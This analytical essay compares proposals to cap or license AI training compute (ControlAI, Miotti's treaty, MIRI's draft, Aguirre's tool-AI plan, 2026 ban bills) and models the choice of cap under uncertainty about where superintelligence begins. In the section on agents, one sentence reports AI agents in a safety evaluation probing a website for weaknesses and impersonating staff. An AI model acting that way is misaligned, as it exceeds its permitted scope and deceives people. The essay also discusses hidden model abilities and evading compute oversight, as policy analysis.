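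A board of experts, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could change them or order the shutdown of a model. The brief has no schedule for reviewing the thresholds, no rule about whether to raise or lower them, and no standard for how good a developer's safety plans must be. The board could approve nearly every application, or it could refuse them all and turn 10^25 FLOP into a cap. For large models, how much the plan would forbid therefore depends more on the board's decisions than on the threshold.

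### From a ban to a licence

Miotti's earlier proposals left much less to a regulator's judgement. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a report for the UK's AI Safety Summit, recommended a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, with an exception only for a new international institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set out the ban as a legal text. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, credits the treaty to Miotti and Akash Wasil.

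The treaty sets two compute thresholds. Above the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. Countries would ban AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use, so the treaty combined compute limits with direct prohibitions before the 2024 plan did.

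| Training compute (FLOP) | 2023 treaty | ControlAI's brief | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^21 | Unregulated | No training licence | Small research models |
| 10^21 to 10^24 | Allowed with safeguards | No training licence | Some early versions of GPT-3 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | Banned | No training licence | DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120B |
| Above 10^25 | Banned | Training licence | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 (largest version), Grok 4, the largest models of late 2026 |

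The argument for 10^24 in *Taking control* is loose. Miotti described the figure as "around the size of ChatGPT" and pointed out that most AI development used far less. He cited a 1998 forecast that computers would match the brain's processing power around the 2020s, GPT-4's high scores in professional exams, and predictions by AI company leaders that human-level AI was a few years away. These might persuade someone that the limit should be low, but 10^23 or 10^25 would fit them about as well. (Miotti also mixed up the directions, warning that somebody could build AGI if the threshold were "set too low".)

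The treaty was stricter than the MIRI draft in one respect. It would require countries to ban the "possession and use" of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold as well as their development, while the MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models. GPT-4 had been on the market for eight months and had used about twenty times the threshold amount of compute, so signatories would have had to withdraw it.

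The treaty was also less carefully drafted. It defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers do most of their training with shorter ones, so on a literal reading most of the arithmetic in a modern training run would not count towards the limit.

Countries would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the Moratorium Threshold. Miotti expected they would have to lower both thresholds as algorithms improved. An international agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The treaty set no minimum period; the later plan added the twenty years.

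ControlAI then raised its compute thresholds. The treaty put developers under special rules at 10^21 FLOP, while the brief requires a training licence at 10^25, ten thousand times higher. The treaty would have banned a model the size of Llama 3.1, but under the brief a company could train one with permission. The brief gives no reason for its figure. Better algorithms can't explain the increase, since they are a reason to lower a threshold. ControlAI may have come to trust the direct prohibitions more, or may have thought that lawmakers would more easily accept a familiar threshold.

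Other proposals with similar aims also differ widely in how much compute would trigger regulation. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Before co-writing the ControlAI plan, Bilge proposed his own treaty, under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10^25, slightly more than the estimated compute of GPT-4.

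### Independent regulators in China

ControlAI's plan calls for national regulators with enough independence from politicians to enforce a licensing system against powerful companies, with powers to stop training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. Critics doubt that this could work in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and enforcement often follows its current priorities. If the leadership or a well-connected company wanted a model to go ahead, the regulator would be under pressure to overlook problems in the paperwork.

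Local governments in China are another difficulty, because their officials gain from economic growth and may protect a successful AI company in their region. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

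The suggested redesign would no longer require regulators to be independent, and would instead require competence and outside verification. It is modeled on China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators within Party-led ministries work alongside IAEA inspectors, an arrangement with a good record. Central inspection teams could monitor local officials, though giving the Party more control carries its own risks. Critics also want the plan to offer, from the start, incentives for China and the United States to stay in, such as access to advanced chips and a share of the benefits from safe AI. The plan doesn't address the risk of a country withdrawing until Phase 1, and China will have less to lose by withdrawing once it can make enough advanced chips itself.

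This objection is more serious for a licence than for a fixed cap. Foreign inspectors can check how many chips a company used and for how long, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a regulator had judged a safety case honestly. Under the MIRI draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve each mid-sized run, so neither country has to trust the other's regulator. ControlAI's more flexible approach would need something similar for its licences.

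### The bills of 2026

By September 2026, bills to ban superintelligent AI had reached legislatures in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). That month, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill from the MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence. The government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

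In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new federal department for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary of the bill, defines superintelligence by capability and gives no compute limit. A system would qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also qualify if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to do so.

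The second test is much easier to meet than MIRI's definition, which requires an AI that could destroy humanity. In 2023 Miotti already cited GPT-4's law exam results as evidence of human-level performance on difficult tasks. If "a broad range" means a few dozen professional and academic subjects, the bill probably covers models in everyday use, and the new department would have to supervise their destruction. If it means nearly everything people can do, the bill covers far less. A ban defined by capability can therefore restrict more than a compute cap, particularly a cap that exempts existing models.

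Sanders and Casar would punish violations with up to twenty years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. They would also pause all "advanced AI development," with no fixed end date, until the department was running and had rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause could affect more developers at first than the ban itself. The summary gives no threshold for "advanced," so the pause might stop a handful of companies or several hundred, depending on where officials set it.

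## Where do tool-AI proposals put the limit, and what do they leave open?

Aguirre would cap training compute at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. He set out the rules in March 2025, in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*. No model had used that much training compute by then. He meant the cap to stop only superintelligence, and left AGI to liability law and licensing. Companies could still build what he calls tool AI, which people can control.

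### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre judges an AI system by three properties. It is autonomous if it can do many-step tasks with little human oversight, general if it can do a wide range of tasks, and intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. He argues that the worst risks come from systems that are strong in all three. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive, and AlphaFold is better than people at its task but just as narrow. A chatbot might answer questions on any subject at expert level, but people could still control it if it could not act on its answers.

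*Engineering the future*, the essay's next chapter, calls these systems tools, though Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are safe. He compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but controllable, rather than to a pet tiger. A system with two of the three properties would still take a major effort to manage. His answer to whether society can manage such tools is "a clear...maybe", and he is hopeful only as long as they stay about as capable as the best systems of early 2025.

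For Aguirre, keeping control has two parts. People should make the key decisions themselves, and anything the system does on its own should come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers already publish such figures for other safety-critical machines. Aguirre hopes developers will eventually prove mathematically that an AI system has certain properties, such as a working off-switch, but he says people can currently do this only for quite short programs and simple properties.

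### Who stops what

A ban needs a clear definition and a way to check compliance. It must also be international, because a developer could otherwise move abroad. Aguirre thinks a compute limit can meet these conditions for superintelligence. He doesn't think anyone can set such a limit for AGI, because people will disagree about whether it already exists. He would instead have national governments discourage AGI through the courts and a licensing agency.

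Under Aguirre's liability rules, developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even without proof of carelessness. Every company involved would be liable, and executives could face criminal charges for the worst negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, provably controllable or small. "Small" means at most a tenth of the compute caps, so no more than 10^26 FLOP. Aguirre expects most companies to avoid building full AGI under these terms. He prefers to start with liability because legislators can act on it quickly, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to come into force. But he accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale disasters, and wants licensing to take over.

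*Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* sort systems into five tiers for this purpose:

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limited risk of major harm, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values |
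| Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition would last until countries agreed to lift the cap.

### Two caps, enforced through chips

The second compute cap limits an AI system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP/s, or about a hundred thousand H100s at top speed, all working on that system's output. Aguirre wants a speed limit because people can't supervise something that thinks far faster than they do. The cap would apply to connected AI models as a group, so a company couldn't avoid it by splitting the work among agents. Developers would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s (about a thousand H100s).

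Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. Each would contain a secret cryptographic key, and a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, would use the key to license a fixed amount of computing. When that ran out, the chip would need new permission. The governor could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages, because no reply can travel faster than light. These controls would apply to clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. One company makes the machines for etching advanced chips and another manufactures most of the chips, so Aguirre thinks governments would need the cooperation of only a handful of firms.

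In his example, the United States would first ask companies to stop new runs above the cap. It would require registration within about a year, and then negotiate an agreement with China and other chip-making countries. An international agency could lower the cap to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable safety.

### Counting a model's ancestors

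The 10^27 limit covers all the computing behind a model's output, not just one training run. Under the rules in the appendixes, an inspector would trace every computation that could have changed the output, including the model's own training, the preparation of its data, and the training of any other AI model that helped make this one.

Suppose a company trains a large model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP. It has that model write practice problems and solutions, which takes another 10^25 FLOP, and then uses them to train a smaller model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model's total is

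(6 × 10^26) + (0.1 × 10^26) + (0.4 × 10^26) = 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP,

or sixteen times what its own training took. If the company also used a second large model, trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, to grade the solutions, the total would be at least 1.05 × 10^27. The small model would then be illegal, even though no single run had used more than 60 per cent of the limit.

A limit that counts a large model's training towards any small model that learns from it would be much harder to evade than a limit on single runs, because a developer couldn't build an illegally large model in secret and sell only a small copy.

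Inference counts too, but a single answer adds almost nothing. The total accumulates only when a system keeps building on its own earlier work. The small model in the first example has 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP left. An agent based on it would use that up in about forty days at the maximum legal speed, or in eleven years at 10^18 FLOP/s. So the legality of most products would depend on their training and ancestry.

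Discarded trial models don't count toward the limit, so a company could train twenty large models, keep the best and report only that one. The tracing of earlier computation also stops wherever a person has made "a significant change to the input", but the appendixes don't define "significant". Developers train on web pages, some of which chatbots wrote, and inspectors are supposed to count an earlier computation unless they have a clear reason to think it made no difference. Read strictly, this rule would add all the computation used to train each of those chatbots to the total for almost every new general-purpose model. Inspectors would presumably make an exception, but they would have to decide how much machine-written text to allow.

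### How the cap caught up with the frontier

When Aguirre published the plan, its cap was about twice the estimated training compute of the largest known model, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26 FLOP). In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative still asked forecasters, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

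Somebody probably has. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes that the company could devote around 200,000 H100s, or an equal amount of computing power in Amazon's chips, to one run. With 8-bit numbers, these perform about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s at top speed. Three months at 40 per cent utilisation gives

(4 × 10^20) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

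Another post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives the same figure for "probably Mythos 5". Both posts estimate it from what the hardware would allow, not from anything Anthropic has disclosed. The largest run that Epoch AI lists as known is still Grok 4, at half the cap. But both posts count only the model's own training, while Aguirre's rules would also count the training of the earlier models it was derived from.

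The cap will soon be well below the frontier if present trends hold. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, twenty times the cap. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) projected that by the end of 2027 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin would be able to complete more than 225 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, the site could reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP in less than a week.

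So the cap in Aguirre's plan, which forbade nothing in March 2025, may already forbid the largest models on sale. It would affect existing products as well as new ones, because the plan prohibits deploying any model above the cap and has no exemption for older models, which it didn't need when no model was that large. The plan might therefore require Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, whereas the MIRI draft would let people keep using it, even though the draft's cap is a thousand times lower.

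Whether Mythos would be legal under the 2025 plan could depend on a technical standard that nobody has written. The estimate for Mythos is in 8-bit operations. In an earlier essay, Aguirre proposed measuring compute in 16-bit operations, with conversion factors for other formats, and the 2025 plan leaves the details to a standards body. If two 8-bit operations counted as one 16-bit operation, the estimate would fall to 6.5 × 10^26, which could make Mythos legal.

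### From 10^25 to 10^27

That earlier essay, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), had a wider aim. It proposed compute limits to prevent all "superhuman general-purpose AI", meaning AI better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The early 2024 revision gave the limits only as N and M, but used 10^25 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP/s when discussing how a cap would affect ordinary hardware. A later revision replaced N and M with numbers.

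| Version | Cap on total compute (FLOP) | Cap on speed (FLOP/s) | Registration of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, revised early 2024 | N (10^25 as an illustration) | M (10^16 as an illustration) | Above 1 per cent of the cap |
| Later revision | 10^26 | 10^16 | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| March 2025 | 10^27 | 10^20 | Above 10^25 FLOP |

Aguirre based the first pair of numbers mainly on GPT-4. It had taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and performed as well as typical people on many tests, so he suggested that 10^25 FLOP might mark the boundary between human-competitive and superhuman AI. He also noted that a rough estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^16 FLOP/s, comes to about 10^25 FLOP over thirty years of learning. For the speed limit, he multiplied the roughly 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP that GPT-4 needed to produce one token by seven tokens a second, which is roughly the pace of human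 thought, and got about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

The speed cap then rose ten-thousandfold, probably because of reasoning models. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test of abstract reasoning. People solve each puzzle in ten to a hundred seconds, so o3 would have to run at around 10^20 FLOP/s to match them. The cap still corresponds to roughly human speed, but for a model that does far more computing before it answers.

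The hundredfold rise in the training cap is harder to explain. One explanation is that liability and licensing were now there to deal with AGI, so the cap had to stop only superintelligence and could be higher. But each cap was also close to the compute used to train the largest models of its time, and a cap that rises with the frontier is weak evidence of where superintelligence begins. The 2025 plan gives no calculation for 10^27, and says that a larger or smaller number might be justified as people learn more about how capability grows with compute.

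### AGI below the cap

Aguirre concedes that a compute limit, "unless it is quite low", is unlikely to stop an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, but he doesn't say how low. (A caption in the same chapter calls the caps a backstop for "avoiding full AGI", which overstates their effect if his concession is right.) If his earlier suggestion was right, the limit would have to be near 10^25 FLOP, which is close to ControlAI's licensing threshold and only ten times MIRI's cap. A developer could therefore obey the 2025 compute limits and still build what most of the essay warns against.

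Compute predicts capability only loosely, even among models released in the same year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet people didn't judge it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

Better algorithms make a fixed compute cap less strict each year. *Keep the Future Human* cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same were true of the most capable models, Aguirre writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". At that rate, 21 months of progress would let a developer get about five times as much from 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. To keep the cap as strict as it was at first, the agency would have had to lower it to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok-3 used. Aguirre expects that the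 cap may have to come down, and that compute might eventually stop mattering much, in which case governments would need rules based on risk or capability.

He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, which relies more on prohibitions, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

### Tools that act by themselves

In early 2025 Aguirre wrote that people were still closely involved in what most AI systems did. Companies now design their leading models to work as agents. Anthropic assesses the safety of Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 in "agentic contexts", including how well they resist malicious attacks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This complicates a speed limit in FLOP/s, which ignores the improvements in memory and in connections between chips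 that also make agents faster. In October 2026 some agents in an outside group's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they didn't reach any private data.

By the definitions in the appendixes, these models probably have all three properties. GPT-4 already counted as strong in generality, and o3 as strong in intelligence. Strong autonomy requires only that a model can perform many-step tasks without significant oversight, or that somebody can easily make it do so. The licensing tier for systems strong in all three properties doesn't require full AGI, which Aguirre defines as doing roughly all human intellectual work at expert level or better. A model qualifies if it reaches expert level on the tasks it does best, over a broad enough range. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six of these models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra,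 real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for an employee, which is good evidence that they fall short of full AGI, but they could still qualify for the licensing tier.

The licensing rules would therefore restrict many more 2026 products than the compute cap would. A company selling a general-purpose agent would have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was limited and show that the agent was aligned with human values, even if it had trained the model with a hundredth of the permitted compute. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a large language model. If officials applied the rules as written, they would have to take most leading agents off the market or require companies to make them passive.

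Making capable general models passive may not be enough. To count as passive, a system has to remain very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". But a fairly simple program can turn a chatbot into an agent by feeding its answers back to it and letting it use other software. In the revised version of his first essay, Aguirre says that developers can make language models into agents with a "wrapper". He gave a 90 per cent chance that combining known techniques would bring AI's ability to pursue goals up to a high human level. People can therefore easily give a very capable general model the third property, and once its weights are public nobody can stop them. Aguirre does want strong restrictions on releasing powerful models openly, but his stated reason is that people could remove the built-in safety measures and get help with, for example, making chemical weapons.

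The liability rules have the opposite weakness. A developer can avoid strict liability just by staying ten times below the caps, however autonomous and capable its model is. Many strong models use less than 10^26 FLOP, and better algorithms will make such models stronger. (The full count of a model's ancestors would disqualify some of them.)

Instead of a single huge model, Aguirre proposes a system of many parts, some AI and some ordinary software, that communicate in ways people can read and check. No part would be close to AGI, though the whole could be general and highly capable. He admits that such a system might take more work to build and be less powerful than one model trained by brute force. A compute cap would help by ruling out the brute-force alternative, but it wouldn't ensure that companies made the parts readable. Aguirre also acknowledges that enough permitted models, networked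 together, might be superhuman. He thinks even that would probably be easier to manage than one giant model, provided that the designers had made it possible to monitor.

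## Does not knowing where superintelligence begins justify a low cap?

The three plans set their limits at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, but nobody has calculated how much compute superintelligence would need. MIRI treats this ignorance as a reason for choosing a low number. In steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody knows how much training compute superintelligence requires.
2. If somebody builds it and it goes wrong, nobody can undo the damage.
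3. The loss would be greater than the benefit people give up by training only smaller models.
4. Therefore the cap should be well below the best guess of the dangerous level.

The premises are reasonable if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks. But they don't determine how far below the best guess the cap should be, which depends on how big the loss and the uncertainty are.

### A model of the trade-off

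Economists have studied a similar problem with natural resources that collapse when people overuse them. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, describes a freshwater reservoir that saltwater will ruin if its level falls too low. The users know that their current use is safe, because nothing has gone wrong so far, but they don't know how much more they could safely take.

For training compute, let F(c) be the chance that superintelligence needs no more than c FLOP. Let B(c) be the benefit of allowing runs up to c, and let L be the loss if somebody builds superintelligence, after allowing for the chance that it turns out well. Assume that sooner or later somebody will use the whole allowance. The expected value of a cap at c is then

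B(c) − L × F(c).

Raising the cap is worthwhile as long as the extra benefit exceeds L times the extra chance of disaster. The best cap is where the two are equal.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the best guess is that superintelligence needs 10^28 FLOP, and that the exponent is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. F is then about 2 per cent at 10^24, 7 per cent at 10^25, 16 per cent at 10^26 and 31 per cent at 10^27. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in the cap brings one unit of benefit. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 adds 4.4 percentage points of risk, so it is worth doing only if L is less than about 23 units. Raising it from 10^26 to 10^27 adds 15 points, so it is worth doing only if L is less than about 7 units.

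The table gives the best cap for different losses and different amounts of uncertainty, considering only caps up to the best guess of 10^28.

| Loss L (units, invented) | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^26.3 | 10^25.7 | 10^25.7 |
| 100 | 10^25.3 | 10^23.1 | 10^21.2 |
| 1,000 | 10^24.5 | 10^21.5 | 10^18.6 |
| 10,000 | 10^23.9 | 10^20.2 | 10^16.6 |

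More uncertainty lowers the best cap a great deal when the loss is large, but hardly changes it when the loss is small. With a standard deviation of 2, MIRI's figure of 10^24 is the best cap only if the loss, L, is about 37 units. Someone who thinks extinction would be more than 37 times as bad as missing one tenfold increase should want a lower cap than MIRI's, and most people who fear extinction probably think it would be far worse than that. With the widest spread and a loss of 10,000 units, the best cap is so low that a single H100 would reach it in under two minutes.

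So the third premise, that the loss exceeds the benefit, is too weak to support any particular cap. The cap can be high if the loss is only slightly greater, but falls far below 10^24 if the loss is vastly greater.

### What the existing models add

The example so far leaves out the fact that companies have already trained dozens of models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none is superintelligent. Diekert gives the formula for taking such evidence into account. If s is the highest level that people know to be safe, the chance that a higher level c is dangerous becomes

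(F(c) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)),

and the chance that s or anything below it is dangerous becomes zero.

Let s be 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4. In the invented example, F was 26 per cent there. Once Grok 4 turns out not to be superintelligent, the risk falls from 2 per cent to zero at 10^24, from 31 per cent to 7 at 10^27, and from 50 per cent to 33 at 10^28. Lowering the cap from Grok 4's level to MIRI's would then lose 2.7 units of benefit without removing any risk. Raising it above Grok 4's level would still be a mistake if L were more than about five units. Nearly any loss that would worry people is that large, so the best cap is almost always exactly at the frontier.

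This result doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, prove a general version for the case where crossing the threshold causes a catastrophe immediately. If the level already reached is high enough that going further isn't worth the risk, the best policy is to stay there. Cutting back is useless, because the present level is safe. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) contains a related proof that someone who has reached a good level and survived should stay there, since they face the same choice in the next period.

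MIRI's comparison with driving through fog toward a cliff leads to the same conclusion. The driver should brake, but the comparison gives no reason to reverse, because the road behind the car is safe.

Diekert also finds that the more valuable the safe level is, the smaller the next step should be, because people have less to gain from going further and more to lose. The usefulness of today's models is therefore a reason not to risk training much larger ones. In his setting, small steps are no safer than a single large one covering the same distance, because surviving a step doesn't show how near the threshold is. He compares this to blowing up a balloon. AI developers would probably get more warning, since a model just short of superintelligence would presumably be very capable. MIRI's point that the best models may be close to dangerous abilities is a warning of this kind. Being that close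 would make it riskier to go above the frontier, but not to stay below it.

Even if algorithms stayed fixed, there would be some reasons to set the cap below the largest safe training run. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Economic dynamics*, a chapter of an economics textbook, compares environmental policy to a scenic viewpoint, where guard rails keep visitors back from the edge because a moment's inattention could kill them. Similarly, a developer might exceed the cap through cheating or bad accounting. If inspectors could miss a tenfold overrun, the cap should be a tenth of the largest safe run, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still fifty times MIRI's limit.

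A model that falls short of superintelligence also shows only that one training method fell short. Somebody might get much more from the same compute by combining known techniques in a way no company has tried. Dozens of well-funded attempts make this less likely but can't rule it out. (Techniques that nobody has yet invented are a separate matter.) These attempts are even weaker evidence that the same compute couldn't produce an automated AI researcher, MIRI's other worry, which would probably take less compute than superintelligence.

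### Abilities nobody has found yet

MIRI warns that tests can miss abilities, so existing models may be more dangerous than they appear. If they are, the frontier isn't known to be safe, and the calculation above overstates its safety.

Liski and Salanié built their model for this kind of situation. They distinguish triggering a catastrophe from the catastrophe itself, which may come much later. For instance, past warming might already have doomed the Greenland ice sheet without anyone being able to tell. They call the chance that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe the "legacy". This chance falls as time passes without a catastrophe, but only slowly if the delay is long.

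In the invented example, the legacy of Grok 4 starts at 26 per cent, the original chance that superintelligence needed no more compute than Grok 4 used. Grok 4 came out seventeen months ago. If hidden dangers took six months on average to surface, the legacy would now be 2 per cent. It would be 15 per cent if they took two years, and 23 per cent if they took ten. Confidence in today's frontier should therefore depend on how long an ability could stay hidden in a model that millions of people use. Two years seems long for an ability as general as superintelligence, though not for a narrower one that appears only after special training.

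How the planner should respond to the legacy depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thinning ice, who can still turn back when the first crack forms and will come to less harm close to the shore. If retreating reduces the damage, a higher legacy calls for a sharper cutback. If it makes little difference, a higher legacy makes the planner less cautious, because the catastrophe is probably coming anyway and there is no point in giving up the benefits before it arrives.

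For AI, turning back would mean withdrawing the models that might have hidden abilities, or restricting what people do with them. The MIRI draft lets people keep using all of them. Its cap on new training would not reduce any danger already present in Grok 4, although its separate limit on post-training may help. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) leave open whether post-training or heavy use of inference could make an existing model dangerous. They point out that if fine-tuning could do it, even a small amount of compute would be dangerous. That supports a tight limit on retraining large models much better than it supports a ban on using 10^25 FLOP to train a new model from scratch.

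A low cap would at least prevent companies from adding more models of uncertain safety to the dozens in use. The benefit depends on whether the next model of a given size is likely to be less safe than those already in use. Even if it is, the case for a low cap would weaken with time. In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner who cuts back a risky activity because of the danger left by past actions later lets it return to its earlier level or higher, as years pass without a catastrophe. A cap based on hidden abilities should therefore include a schedule for raising it, which the MIRI draft lacks.

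Secrecy makes the safe level harder to identify. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) shows that decision-makers who can observe past actions can work out how much risk has built up and follow the best path from there. It connects the case where they can't observe past actions with the precautionary principle. AI companies often keep their compute secret, so a regulator in December 2026 could be fairly sure only that training runs up to about Grok 4's size have not led to disaster.

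### How low could the argument go?

No existing model is superintelligent, but when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted its reasoning on LessWrong, one commenter still thought superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100. At a realistic 40 per cent utilisation, that much computation would take about 70 hours and cost $140 in chip rental.

In the essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes makes a detailed case that the dangerous level of training compute is very low. He expects superintelligence to come not from language models, however large they get, but from a learning algorithm closer to the human brain's, which nobody has yet worked out. Byrnes guesses that such an AI could learn to think at human level and speed on something like a single gaming graphics card. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take no more than thirty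 person-years of research, and tens of thousands of groups around the world would be able to train one. On this view, the fact that Grok 4 is not superintelligent is no evidence about the dangerous level, because Grok 4 is the wrong kind of system.

Byrnes could easily be wrong, and his argument depends on a discovery that may never come. But someone who argues for a low cap because the dangerous level is unknown can't dismiss him for that reason. If this uncertainty justifies lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24, then a 1 per cent chance that Byrnes or the commenter is right should justify lowering it to 10^20, since the loss would be the same. To enforce that cap, governments would have to stop anyone from using one advanced chip for three days without permission. Byrnes thinks regulation of such small-scale research is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. The commenter also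 concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit of 10^20.

A cap reduces risk only where governments can enforce it. If E is the lowest enforceable cap, lowering the legal limit below E continues to reduce the benefits but leaves the risk close to F(E), because only honest developers would obey the lower limit.

The value of E depends on how many chips a cheat can hide and for how long. On the MIRI drafters' assumptions about chip speed, a secret run lasting one year would reach the following totals:

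| Hidden H100s | FLOP in one year |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^26 |

Scher and colleagues have doubts about finding clusters of a hundred to a thousand chips, so E is probably between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the cap they propose.

Even a law that misses some cheats will deter others, though, and a secret run of 10^24 FLOP needs hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips and skilled staff who might talk. If the dangerous level is near 10^24, stopping nine attempts out of ten would be very valuable. It would be much less valuable if the level is 10^20, because there would be several thousand attempts and hundreds would still get through. The difficulty of enforcement thus gives MIRI a reason to set the cap somewhere around 10^24 and not lower, but it would support a different cap if governments became better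 at finding chips.

### Precautionary principles

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* surveys a large literature on uncertain threats of severe harm. The best-known precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this principle of international law could also apply to extinction from AI, because the science is unsettled.

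Some critics think the Rio version is trivial, since nobody demands absolute proof before acting. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that it rules out any decision method that leads to inaction when information is missing. A cost-benefit analysis that needs reliable probabilities would be an example. This is a good answer to people who want to wait until somebody has measured the dangerous level. It supports having a cap, but it would support a cap of 10^26 FLOP just as much as one of 10^24.

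A more demanding version uses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is far too timid if applied everywhere, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, restricts it to cases that meet four conditions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable. The people deciding must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have unacceptable possible outcomes, and those outcomes must be realistic.

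MIRI's case clearly meets the condition about probabilities. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because MIRI says that too low a threshold would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". A defender could reply, as the economist Jonathan Aldred does for precaution in general, that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Extinction is surely one of them, so the question is whether it is a realistic outcome of the option being rejected. It may be for training runs well above the frontier, but it is hard to see how a new run of 10^25 FLOP with the methods of 2025 could realistically lead to extinction when companies have already completed dozens of runs that size.

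Maximin also gives no reason to prefer a cap of 10^24 to one of 10^26 if the dangerous level might be as low as 10^20. A secret run could then produce superintelligence under any cap that governments can enforce, so the worst outcome would be the same with either cap.

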